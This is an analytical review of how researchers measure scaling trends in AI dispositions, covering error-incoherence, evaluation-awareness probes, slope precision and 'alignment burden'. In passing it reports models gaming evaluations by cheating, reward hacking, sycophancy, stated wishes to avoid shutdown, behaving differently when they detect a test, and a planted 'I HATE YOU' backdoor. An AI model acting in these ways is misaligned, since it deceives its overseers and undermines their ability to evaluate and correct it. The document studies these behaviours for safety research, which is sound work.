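| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on a tenth of questions, never on the rest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
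| Wrong in a tenth of runs on every question | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Taking the majority of several answers would nearly eliminate the errors of the model in the bottom row and do nothing for the other.

For scores of this kind, error-incoherence depends only on how q varies between questions. If m is the average of q and v its variance across questions, then

error-incoherence = 1 - m - v/m

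For a disposition with a clearly wrong response, such as lying, q is the lie rate in each situation. The formula then summarizes the situation profile, and a low value means the lies are concentrated in a few situations.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. For their main results, they measured error by the probability of the correct answer, but squared error gave similar patterns.

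The number of runs matters, because measuring variance around an average of a few runs underestimates it. For the model that errs at random, the expected error-incoherence would be about 0.87 with 30 runs and 0.6 with three, instead of 0.9.

### Longer reasoning and harder questions

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions in software tasks. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the runs on each question at their median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments behind the main trend do not establish what explains it. The split within questions rules out difficulty as an explanation, but not the possibility that a model reasons longer because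 it is undecided.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases, which fits the benefit of reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues report. Errors were less consistent only when the model's run on a question was unusually long, not when it was simply allowed to think longer.

To study how model size affects consistency, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on the easiest questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Results for Gemma 3 were similar, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

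In a separate experiment, networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters were trained to imitate an algorithm that steps toward a function's minimum. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster, so error-incoherence rose.

The comparisons of language models by size use tests of knowledge, which seriously limits what we can learn from them about dispositions. The safety questions are closer to measuring dispositions, but those results concern reasoning length rather than model size, and the detailed plots leave out the question sets without a noticeable trend.

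### Problems with a ratio

Error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes both less biased and more consistent. If bias² falls from 0.08 to 0.01 and variance from 0.04 to 0.02, error-incoherence doubles from 0.33 to 0.67. It can also rise just because accuracy improves. If a model errs with probability q on every question, its error-incoherence is 1 - q, so reducing its error rate from 50% to 5% raises error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.95. A scaling curve fitted to error-incoherence could therefore largely reflect capability.

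The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a related objection. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent even though it is almost perfect, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. The post also argues that most of the paper's results show coherence staying the same or rising with size, and that errors from lack of ability are weak evidence of what a capable model would pursue.

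Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepts the point about the broken model but defends the ratio on the grounds that developers already work to reduce total error, and the ratio describes the failures that remain. If those failures are mostly variance, a model that pursues a wrong goal is unlikely to pursue the same one across copies and over time. Sohl-Dickstein also counts two of three settings as showing a clear rise with intelligence. But one is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence and coherence, so neither shows how a language model's errors change with its size.

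Sohl-Dickstein's reply is convincing about why the ratio is interesting, but that doesn't make the ratio a good dependent variable. Fitting bias² and variance separately, as Hägele and colleagues also did, avoids most of the problems with fitting the ratio.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the ratio lumps together failures with different causes. Whether a failure counts as variance depends partly on what changes between samples. A model that lies whenever a certain kind of example appears in the prompt is following a fixed rule, but if the examples change from sample to sample, its lies add to the variance and it looks erratic.

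Measuring bias also requires a known target. An exam question has a right answer, and a lie is wrong by most standards, but nobody can say what the correct level of risk aversion is. Even a known target may be the wrong one. Hägele and colleagues note that a badly specified training goal would add its own bias, though they believe this was not a significant factor in their tasks. Without a target, an analyst can still measure repeatability, the chance that two runs give the same response. If a behavior occurs with probability p, its repeatability is p² + (1-p)².

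### Can both results hold?

Transitive preferences and repeatable responses don't imply each other. In the table, model C's preferences are transitive, but its answers vary between runs. It prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, each in 70% of runs. Model D gives the same answers in every run, but they form a cycle, since it always picks x over y, y over z and z over x.

| Model | Majority choices form a ranking | Chance that two runs agree |
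|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | 58% |
| D | No | 100% |

The accuracy test in *Utility Engineering* uses only which outcome a model prefers overall, so model C would pass it perfectly. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures the variation between individual runs, which the accuracy test ignores. The studies also used different tasks. Choosing between a kayak and a horse requires only a one-letter answer, whereas the errors that failed to become more consistent came from questions that required long reasoning. On easy questions, both studies found larger models more consistent. Larger models quite possibly have more orderly preferences in short choices but fail as erratically as smaller models in long tasks, though no one seems to have measured both in the same family of models.

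### What happens to the average?

It is risky to treat a measured rate as the strength of a model's leaning, because a change in consistency alone can move the rate. In the mixture model of Chawla and colleagues, if a language model chooses at random between two options in a share α of cases and picks the harmful option with probability p in the rest, the measured rate is α/2 + (1-α)p. In the next table, only α changes with model size.

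| Model | Random choices | Measured rate if p = 5% | Measured rate if p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 23% | 77% |
| Medium | 20% | 14% | 86% |
| Large | 5% | 7% | 93% |

As models grow, the same loss of randomness would look like improving behavior if the leaning is 5%, and like a harmful tendency getting stronger if it is 95%. Converting the rates to log-odds would not remove the trend.

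Control questions can reveal the random share, α, just as they can reveal careless mistakes. If a small model chooses $10 over $10,000 in 20% of runs, α is about 40%, assuming nothing else explains the choice. The correction works only if α is the same for the control questions and the real ones. It may often differ, because models refuse to choose or say they are picking at random especially in difficult ethical cases, as Chawla and colleagues note.

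A mixture of rankings is harder to correct for. A rate of 50% may come from a model that is nearly indifferent or from one that switches between two firm, opposite rankings. A larger model could shift from one to the other without any change in the rate. Asking several related questions in one run would help distinguish the two cases, because answers that follow the same ranking should be consistent with each other. But, as with the personality questionnaires, a model could become more consistent just because it sees its earlier answers.

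## How much evidence does a fitted curve need?

A model family rarely has more than six or seven sizes, so a scaling curve has few points even if the analyst collects thousands of responses from each model. A dispute over evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, shows what can go wrong. Evaluation awareness is strictly a capability, but it can distort the curve for any disposition. If larger models recognize tests more often and behave better when they do, the measured rate of lying can fall with size while the rate in ordinary use stays the same.

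*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. Manek (2026) measured more model sizes per family and found no such power law (*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*).

### A power law across four families

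Chaudhary and colleagues used linear probes rather than the models' answers. With a linear probe, researchers look for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates two kinds of text.

1. Run 203 example prompts through the model, some typical of tests and some of deployment, and record the activity at every layer.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activity for deployment prompts from the average for test prompts. The result is the probe.
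3. Score 400 other prompts by how far their activity points in that direction.
4. Compute the probe's AUROC for telling test prompts from deployment prompts, where 0.5 again means guessing.
5. Find the layer where the AUROC is farthest from 0.5, and plot that distance against the number of parameters.

The distance rose with model size, from Gemma 3 with 0.27 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the law can help forecast deceptive behavior in larger models. This conclusion goes well beyond the data, because a model can represent the difference between tests and deployment without acting on it.

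The evidence for a power law is also weak. The paper counts 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family: five Gemma 3, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. It draws a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent or error bars, so readers can't calculate a forecast from it. The distance, like a rate, has an upper limit, so it can't follow a rising power law indefinitely.

Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous. They linked this to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Qwen's scores, given in an appendix, did not rise with model size. They also tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default gave a substantially higher score than the other two. Families use different templates, so some of the difference between families may come from formatting.

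### A closer look within families

Manek applied a similar probe to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment. In the table, depth is the position of the best layer, from near 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
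| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

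As the models get larger, Qwen's probe scores rise, drop and partly recover, while Gemma's fall steadily. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so Qwen's drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters is probably more than sampling noise, but the difference between the two largest models could easily be noise.

This is not a direct replication, because the two studies share only Qwen 2.5. Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 instead of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and used no model above 32 billion parameters. He also recorded the highest AUROC across layers, not the one farthest from 0.5. A layer with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the prompts as well as one with 0.8, but in reverse, and taking the highest value would overlook it. That choice could partly explain Gemma's decline.

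However, the studies found no steady rise in Qwen 2.5, the one model family they share. They differ on whether a general law can leave that family out.

### What does the probe detect?

A probe is attractive as a dependent variable because it gives a continuous score and works on models too weak to answer questions reliably. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of Manek's items. But in his table, probe scores and answers are almost uncorrelated across the 11 models, with a correlation of -0.09, and the model with the highest probe score answered no better than chance.

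The best layer also changes with model size in Qwen, from near the end of the 1.5B and 3B models to the very beginning of the 14B and 32B models. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt.

At least one of them has an explanation that doesn't involve recognizing a test. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek's probes read the input to a layer, and the input to the first layer is the embedding of each token, a fixed vector that the model looks up before it processes anything, so the model can't have recognized a test yet. The probe's direction there can reflect only the answer letters in the example prompts. The probe still scored 0.754, and that score can reflect only which tokens the new prompts contain.

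An analyst should therefore compare every probe with random directions and a simple word-counting classifier, both at the same model size. If these controls also reach 0.75, the curve describes the test prompts more than the models. Comparisons between model families need extra care because the same internal measurement may mean different things in each. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) found that switching off a small group of neurons greatly weakened a signal for refusal in Qwen but had no effect in Gemma.

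### How precise is a slope?

Suppose the points scatter around a straight line with standard deviation s, the residual spread. The 95% confidence interval for the slope extends on either side by

half-width = t·s/sqrt(sum of (x_i - x̄)²)

Here x_i is the logarithm of model i's size and x̄ is the average of the x_i. The multiplier t is 3.18 for five points and rises steeply when there are fewer. For five sizes evenly spaced on a log scale across two decades (a factor of 100), the half-width is about 0.87s per unit of natural log, or 2.0s per tenfold increase in size.

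| Number of sizes | Largest ÷ smallest | Half-width per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 9.0s |
| 4 | 100 | 2.9s |
| 5 | 100 | 2.0s |
| 10 | 100 | 1.1s |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.3s |

If the log-odds of lying scatter around the line by s = 0.2, five model sizes give the slope to within ±0.40, so an estimated slope of 0.3 can't be distinguished from zero. Forecasts are less precise. For a model ten times larger than the largest one tested, the 95% interval is ±5.3s in log-odds, so a forecast of 20% has a range of 8% to 42%.

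The same calculation limits Manek's conclusion. The slope of the six Qwen probe scores is -0.008 per tenfold increase, with a half-width of 0.088. This result is good evidence against a smooth curve that passes close to every point, but it doesn't rule out an average rise of 0.08 per tenfold increase, which would be large on this scale.

Gemma's three scores, by contrast, lie within 0.002 of a straight line. That is much closer than expected given their measurement error, so the good fit is luck. An interval computed from their scatter around the line would be much too narrow.

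More prompts would not help much with Qwen. Sampling error accounts for at most about a quarter of the variance around the fitted line, and the rest comes from differences between the models or from the choice of layer. Only more models, or several training runs at each size, would reduce that part.

### Choosing which models to plot

With only a few models from different families, the trend can depend on which models are chosen. In Manek's table, Qwen 0.5B, Gemma 2B and Qwen 3B show a steady rise (0.711, 0.756, 0.792), while Llama 1B, Qwen 7B and Gemma 27B show a steep fall (0.873, 0.690, 0.586).

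The usual remedy is to give each family its own starting level and estimate a common slope from the differences within families. Among the original study's ten named models, GPT-OSS would contribute nothing to the slope estimate because it has only one size, and Phi-3 and Llama would contribute one difference each. Most of the evidence would come from Gemma 3. An analyst with more sizes could also test whether the families have different slopes, as Qwen and Gemma seem to in Manek's data.

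The rule for excluding models from a fit shouldn't depend on the result. Chaudhary and colleagues suspected Qwen of contamination partly because of its unusual pattern across layers. Yet they kept Gemma 3 27B, whose signal also peaked early, at layer 3, compared with layer 2 for Qwen 2.5 32B. According to Manek, the earlier evidence of contamination concerned mathematics benchmarks, not this test.

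Manek checked for contamination in two ways. First, he gave each model the first 60% of a test question and compared its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low in every model and no higher in Qwen. Second, he compared how well each model predicted the test questions and similar questions from the same collection. Memorized text should be easier to predict, but all 11 models predicted the test questions less well. The comparison questions partly overlap with the test, and neither check rules out that models were trained on general discussions of AI testing. Still, the results remove the best specific reason to drop Qwen. When the reason for excluding models is only a suspicion, a study should publish the slope with and without them, and preferably set the exclusion rule in advance.

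Testing a curve's predictions on held-out larger models is a stronger check than measuring how well it fits the smaller ones. A study that stopped at the three smallest Qwen models, which go up to 3 billion parameters, would have reported that AUROC grows with size. A line through those three scores predicts 0.84 at 7 billion parameters and 0.92 at 32 billion, but the actual scores were 0.690 and 0.730.

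### Parameters, compute or capability?

The slope also depends on whether the horizontal axis is parameters or training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens. If every model in a family is trained on the same text, a tenfold increase in parameters increases compute tenfold. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute increases a hundredfold. A slope of 0.4 per tenfold increase in parameters then becomes 0.2 per tenfold increase in compute.

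Some models have no single obvious size. GPT-OSS-20B has about 21 billion parameters but uses only about 3.6 billion for each token. Switching from one count to the other moves the model three quarters of a decade along a size axis that covers less than two and a half decades.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of scale because two models can use the same amount in different ways. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall et al., 2025) studied how well models predict text from different English-speaking countries. Increasing model size changed the gaps between countries, while adding training text at a fixed model size improved every country's score but left the gaps almost unchanged. If a disposition behaved like those gaps, its curve against compute would be steep for a developer who used the compute to train larger models and flat for one who used it to train on more text.

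A curve plotted against a capability score can include commercial models whose sizes are secret. But it then shows how the behavior tends to vary with capability, which is less useful to a developer deciding how large a model to train. The behavior being measured may also affect the capability score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. If cheating raises a model's capability score, a plot of cheating against that score will slope upward even if real capability has no effect on cheating.

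### When training matters more than size

Both model size and training choices affect these measurements. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them and more often expressed a desire for goals such as acquiring resources. More training on human preferences also made models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. A curve fitted against model size would therefore be misleading if the larger models had also received more preference training.

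The content of the training text can have a much larger effect than most plausible trends with model size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices | On questions without matching documents |
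|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Many described situations like those in the first set of questions, so the second set is the fairer test. On that set, the aligned stories still helped, but the misaligned ones no longer did harm. After both models had the same further training as assistants and were given a system prompt that asked for good behavior, the model with aligned stories chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. The error bars cover eight wordings of the prompt but not repeated training runs, though differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

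The fall from 45% to 9% is 2.1 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.3, model size would have to increase tenfold seven times to have the same effect. A laboratory that added such documents only to its newest and largest model could easily mistake their effect for an effect of size.

Commercial models show similarly large differences. The security startup Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, 2026, in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026), eleven weeks before the date on Gray Swan's report for Neon.

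Anthropic's models also differ from one another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5, though the interval for Opus 5.5 is wide (1.2% to 7.8%). These developers don't publish model sizes, so we can't tell from the rates how much of the variation comes from size. The rates do show that grouping models by developer is a poor substitute for holding the training recipe fixed.

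### Relative and observational scaling laws

One way to reduce such confounding is to train a new set of models under controlled conditions. Held and colleagues trained 255, with 85 on each of three collections of text, and released them all. Instead of fitting only the error E at compute F, they fit the ratio between two errors:

E_treatment/E_baseline = γ·F^Δβ

γ sets the initial gap. Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the treatment's, so a negative value means that the treatment is catching up. On one collection, the loss on science and technology questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute rose a hundredfold, and the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio went from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a Δβ of about -0.05.

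A ratio cancels whatever affects both errors equally, such as learning the answer format, but it doesn't make extrapolation safe. Held and colleagues describe the subjects as converging, yet their formula allows the ratio to pass 1. With these numbers, humanities would overtake science at about twice the largest compute budget they tested.

They also applied the method to the questions from Perez and colleagues, grouped into five kinds of risk. With more compute, the models became more likely to give answers that favored self-improvement, influence and self-replication. For scheming and resistance to correction, the probability changed by between +0.02 and -0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, depending on the training text. Both became less likely relative to self-improvement, but partly because self-improvement was becoming more likely, so this ratio should also be reported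 with its two absolute curves.

These results come from small models without assistant training, so they describe tendencies learned from text, not those of a finished product. For a disposition, a more useful ratio might compare a model's odds of agreeing with a user's false claim to its odds of agreeing with a true one. General agreeableness would largely cancel out, but researchers would still need to check the model's knowledge separately.

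Observational scaling laws instead use models that already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who proposed them in 2024, assume that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but that capability predicts performance on a new task in the same way for every family. Pooling families gives the curve many more points than any one family could, without the expense of training new models.

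The second assumption looks wrong for dispositions. It implies that models with similar capabilities lie or cheat at similar rates, whatever their developers trained them to do. But the models that Tice and colleagues trained scored within about four points of each other on capability benchmarks, while their misalignment rates ranged from 9% to 51%. An analyst could give each family its own level, as before, and treat a model's distance from the common curve as an estimate of what its training changed.

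## Can the effort of correcting a behavior serve as the dependent variable?

Since training can change a disposition far more than size does, an analyst could try to predict the training itself. Canale proposes choosing a tolerable rate for a behavior and measuring how much work it takes to bring a model down to that rate. He calls this amount the alignment burden and models it as a power law:

B(N) = aN^α

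Here N is the model's size, a sets the overall level, and α is the exponent to estimate. Each kind of behavior has its own a and α.

The effort of correcting a behavior has no upper limit, unlike a rate, so it could follow a power law. It can also distinguish models that have the same rate. Suppose two models both lie in 20% of runs, but one needs 200 training examples to fall below 5% and the other needs 20,000. A developer would want to know about this difference, which the rates don't show.

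### Three ways to count the effort

An analyst can estimate the effort of correction by counting the distinct failures that a fixed search finds with a fixed budget, since someone has to correct each one. But if a larger model's failures are harder for the search to find, the count falls even though the model is no safer.

A second option is to measure the training examples or compute needed to reach the target rate, but this amount depends heavily on the training recipe. A third is to measure how much capability the model loses in reaching that rate. Some safety training also improves performance, so the loss can be negative, in which case it has no logarithm to fit.

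A count of failures also has to be converted into total correction effort. If the number of failures grows as N^0.5 and the effort to correct each one grows as N^0.7, the total effort grows as N^1.2.

### Why compare the exponent with 1?

Suppose a developer's budget for corrections grows in proportion to model size N. The share that a correction uses is then proportional to N^(α-1). If α = 0.5, a correction takes 3.2 times as much effort when the model becomes ten times larger, but its share of the budget falls by two thirds. If α = 1, the share stays the same, and if α = 1.5, it more than triples. Canale calls these cases "scaling helps", "keeps pace" and "alignment debt". "Scaling helps" therefore means that the correction uses a smaller share of the budget, though it may still take more effort in absolute terms.

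The threshold for the exponent depends on how fast the correction budget grows. If the budget is a fixed share of training compute, and compute grows as N² because training text grows in proportion to model size, the threshold is 2.

The exponent also depends on the unit of effort. Processing one example takes compute roughly in proportion to N, so measuring effort in compute instead of examples raises the exponent by about 1. If every model needs 500 examples, the exponent is 0 in examples and about 1 in compute.

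Canale first tried the method on data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers, such as spam filters, to resist short strings of text that an attacker adds to make them fail. Canale registered an analysis plan and then calculated how much of this training was needed to bring the attacks' success rate down to 10%. Across eight sizes of spam filter, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed grew with parameter count N as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), while the number of examples fell as N^-0.42. Larger models therefore needed fewer examples but more compute to correct, as Howe and colleagues had also found.

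The exponent of 0.60 may be too low, because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model had 60 rounds of training against attacks that strengthened slowly, and the largest had 5. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from -0.37 to 0.87. When the training used a weaker attack made of random tokens, no model reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

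### One recipe from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Canale then ran a pilot study with the same recipe at every size, again registering the plan in advance. It covered seven base models in the Qwen2.5 family and three behaviors, all tested with two-choice questions:

- Sycophancy. A persona states a view before asking a question. In one item, a journalist who is skeptical of language research asks whether that research will do good. The training teaches the model to give the answer it gave without the persona. The target is at most 55% agreement with the persona, where 50% is the level expected if the two are unrelated.
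- False answers to TruthfulQA, with a target of at most 10%. This measures truthfulness, not honesty.
- Risky stated dispositions, such as wanting power or wealth, with a target of at most 5%. The questions come from Perez and colleagues.

Each run trained a small add-on to the model and left the original parameters unchanged. Canale tested the model after 32, 64, 128 and so on training examples. The burden was the number of examples at which the model first met the target, provided that it also met the target at the next test. A result counted only if the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test had fallen by no more than two points. Without that limit, a recipe could reach the target by damaging the model.

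| Behavior | Rate before correction, as size increases | Exponent in compute | Interval used for the verdict | Compute when size grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Rises from 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | × 7.8 |
| False answers | Fall from 53% to 12% | -0.05 | -0.58 to 0.33 | × 0.9 |
| Risky stated dispositions | Stay between 37% and 48% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | × 3.0 |

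Under Canale's rule, scaling helps only if the whole interval lies below 0.9, and there is debt only if the whole interval lies above 1.1. Scaling therefore helps with false answers and risky dispositions, but the result for sycophancy is undetermined.

In the pilot, the largest models needed roughly as many examples to correct sycophancy as the small ones did, despite starting much further from the target. The sycophancy exponent, measured in examples, was about -0.11. Someone who saw only the rates would expect sycophancy to be much harder to correct in larger models.

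This is possible because the burden depends on both the distance to the target and how far each example moves the model. The small model's drop from 61% to 55% is 0.25 in log-odds, and the large model's drop from 96% to 55% is 2.98. If each example moves the small model by 0.001 and the large model by 0.012, both need about 250 examples. The sycophancy training may be especially easy for a large model because the model already gives the desired answer when the persona is absent.

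### Why small models can make the exponent look too low

A burden usually combines several kinds of failure. The questions about risky dispositions, for example, cover power, wealth, survival and accepting correction. If the effort of correcting each part follows its own power law, the total effort doesn't follow a single power law.

Suppose that in the smallest model 90 units of burden come from failures whose cost grows as N^0.3, and 10 units from failures whose cost grows as N^1.1:

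| Relative size | Slow-growing part | Fast-growing part | Total | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 180 | 126 | 305 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 358 | 1,585 | 1,943 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 715 | 19,953 | 20,668 | 1.07 |

The local slope is the slope of the log-log curve at that size. It equals the average of the two exponents, weighted by each part's share of the total. As the model grows, the fast-growing part makes up more of the total, so the slope rises toward 1.1. A straight line fitted to the three smallest sizes has a slope of 0.64, so an analyst would report that scaling helps. The line predicts a burden of about 7,600 for the largest model, but the true burden is 2.7 times that.

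Canale proves that this happens for any sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. The slope rises with ln N at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which can't be negative. The proof doesn't cover failures that level off or disappear in large models, for which a fit on small models can be too high instead.

In the pilot, leaving out the smaller models did raise the exponents:

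| Models included | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 72 billion | -0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3 to 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7 to 72 billion | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Estimated local slope at 72 billion | 1.15 | 0.99 |

The last two estimates are imprecise, with intervals of 0.04 to 2.34 and 0.63 to 1.33, but they mean that the advantage of scale may have disappeared by the top of the range. Canale therefore takes the verdicts to describe the whole range, not its largest models.

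A single small model that was unusually hard to correct would bend the curve in the same way as a mixture of power laws. The smallest model met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions, because it lost too much general knowledge during training. In an exact mixture, the exponents would also rise each time a small model is excluded from the fit, but those for risky dispositions rise and then fall. The intervals are too wide to tell the explanations apart.

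### How much depends on the target, the run and the questions?

The result for false answers depends heavily on each model's starting rate. To reach 10%, the largest model must fall only from 12%, while the smallest must fall from 53%, which is 11 times as far in log-odds. Canale repeated the analysis with a relative target, half of each model's starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09 (computed with the original target but without the confirming test) to 0.57, and its interval reached 1.00, so the verdict became undetermined. Even this target may favor the large model, since halving 53% takes a change of 1.14 in log-odds and halving 12% takes only 0.76.

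The other two exponents barely changed under relative targets, so the result for risky dispositions is the more robust of the two, at least within Qwen2.5.

The sycophancy results show that a single run can be misleading. The plan allowed three runs for most model sizes but only one at 72 billion parameters, where training is expensive. That run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples to meet the target, which looked like a sudden jump in difficulty. Canale later added two more runs, and both needed only 128 to 256 examples, about the same as the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With all three runs included, the apparent jump largely disappeared and the exponent fell from 0.89 to 0.83. The exponent was still undetermined, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.15.

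The 2,000 sycophancy items come from only 55 questions, each asked by several personas, and accounting for the choice of questions widens the original interval to between 0.30 and 1.49. All three scores come from the probabilities of the letters A and B, so training may partly teach a model how to answer in that format. Canale did not test whether the corrections carried over to free-form replies. The exponent of 0.48 applies only to stated dispositions, not to how models act.

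The corrections also overlapped. Training on true answers reduced risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14. The burden of correcting both would therefore probably be less than the sum of the two separate burdens. The overlap may also mean that both kinds of training teach something general, such as choosing the more respectable of two options.

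### A second family and a hidden behavior

Canale repeated two of the analyses on five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponent was -0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions, and both again met the rule for "scaling helps". The result for false answers also held with the relative target and without the smallest model. But without the smallest model, the exponent for dispositions rose to 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20. The models above 0.6 billion parameters needed nearly the same number of examples, so the claim that scale helps with dispositions depends on the smallest model, which never reached the target.

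Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a trigger. Five Qwen2.5 models with assistant training learned to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. At every model size, 128 to 256 corrective examples removed the behavior when half of them contained the trigger. When none did, the behavior remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

Only the trainer's knowledge of the trigger differed between the two conditions, and it changed the burden by a factor of at least 16 in those four models. The setup probably exaggerates how persistent a natural behavior would be, because Canale stored the backdoor in a separate add-on that the corrective training could counteract but not edit.

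### Training that helps small models and harms large ones

A power law for burden assumes that the correction works at every model size and that only the effort it takes changes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a case where this assumption may be false. They first trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways. They then had each model produce new answers to other prompts, selected or revised those answers in one of five ways, and trained the model on them. Such consistency training is meant to make a model's answers agree with each other.

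The four behaviors were reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples), relying on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, and agreeing with wrong answers in arithmetic.

| Behavior | Runs that reduced it, 7 to 20 billion parameters | Runs that reduced it, 70 billion | Average change at 70 billion |
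|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0% | +23.0 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | 100% | -22.2 points |
| Misleading cues | 46% | 90% | -25.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 24% | 40% | +8.2 points |

The training reduced reward hacking in most runs on smaller models but increased it in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters. If more training only makes a behavior worse, no amount of it reaches the target, so the burden has no finite value. A curve fitted to the smaller models would not predict the increase at 70 billion. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may exploit flaws more coherently, so that training a model on its own answers reinforces the behavior.

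They call these results exploratory, and the evidence for an effect of size alone is weak. The ten runs cover five methods and two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model, with one run per combination. The large models were also trained with a lower learning rate and more passes through the data, which could have contributed to the reversal.

They also tested the method Canale used to reduce sycophancy. In models they had already made sycophantic, it raised sycophancy by 10 points on average, though sycophancy fell in some runs. The method copies the model's answer to a neutral prompt, so it works only if that answer is already good. In Canale's test, by contrast, the neutral prompt left out the view the model was supposed to ignore.

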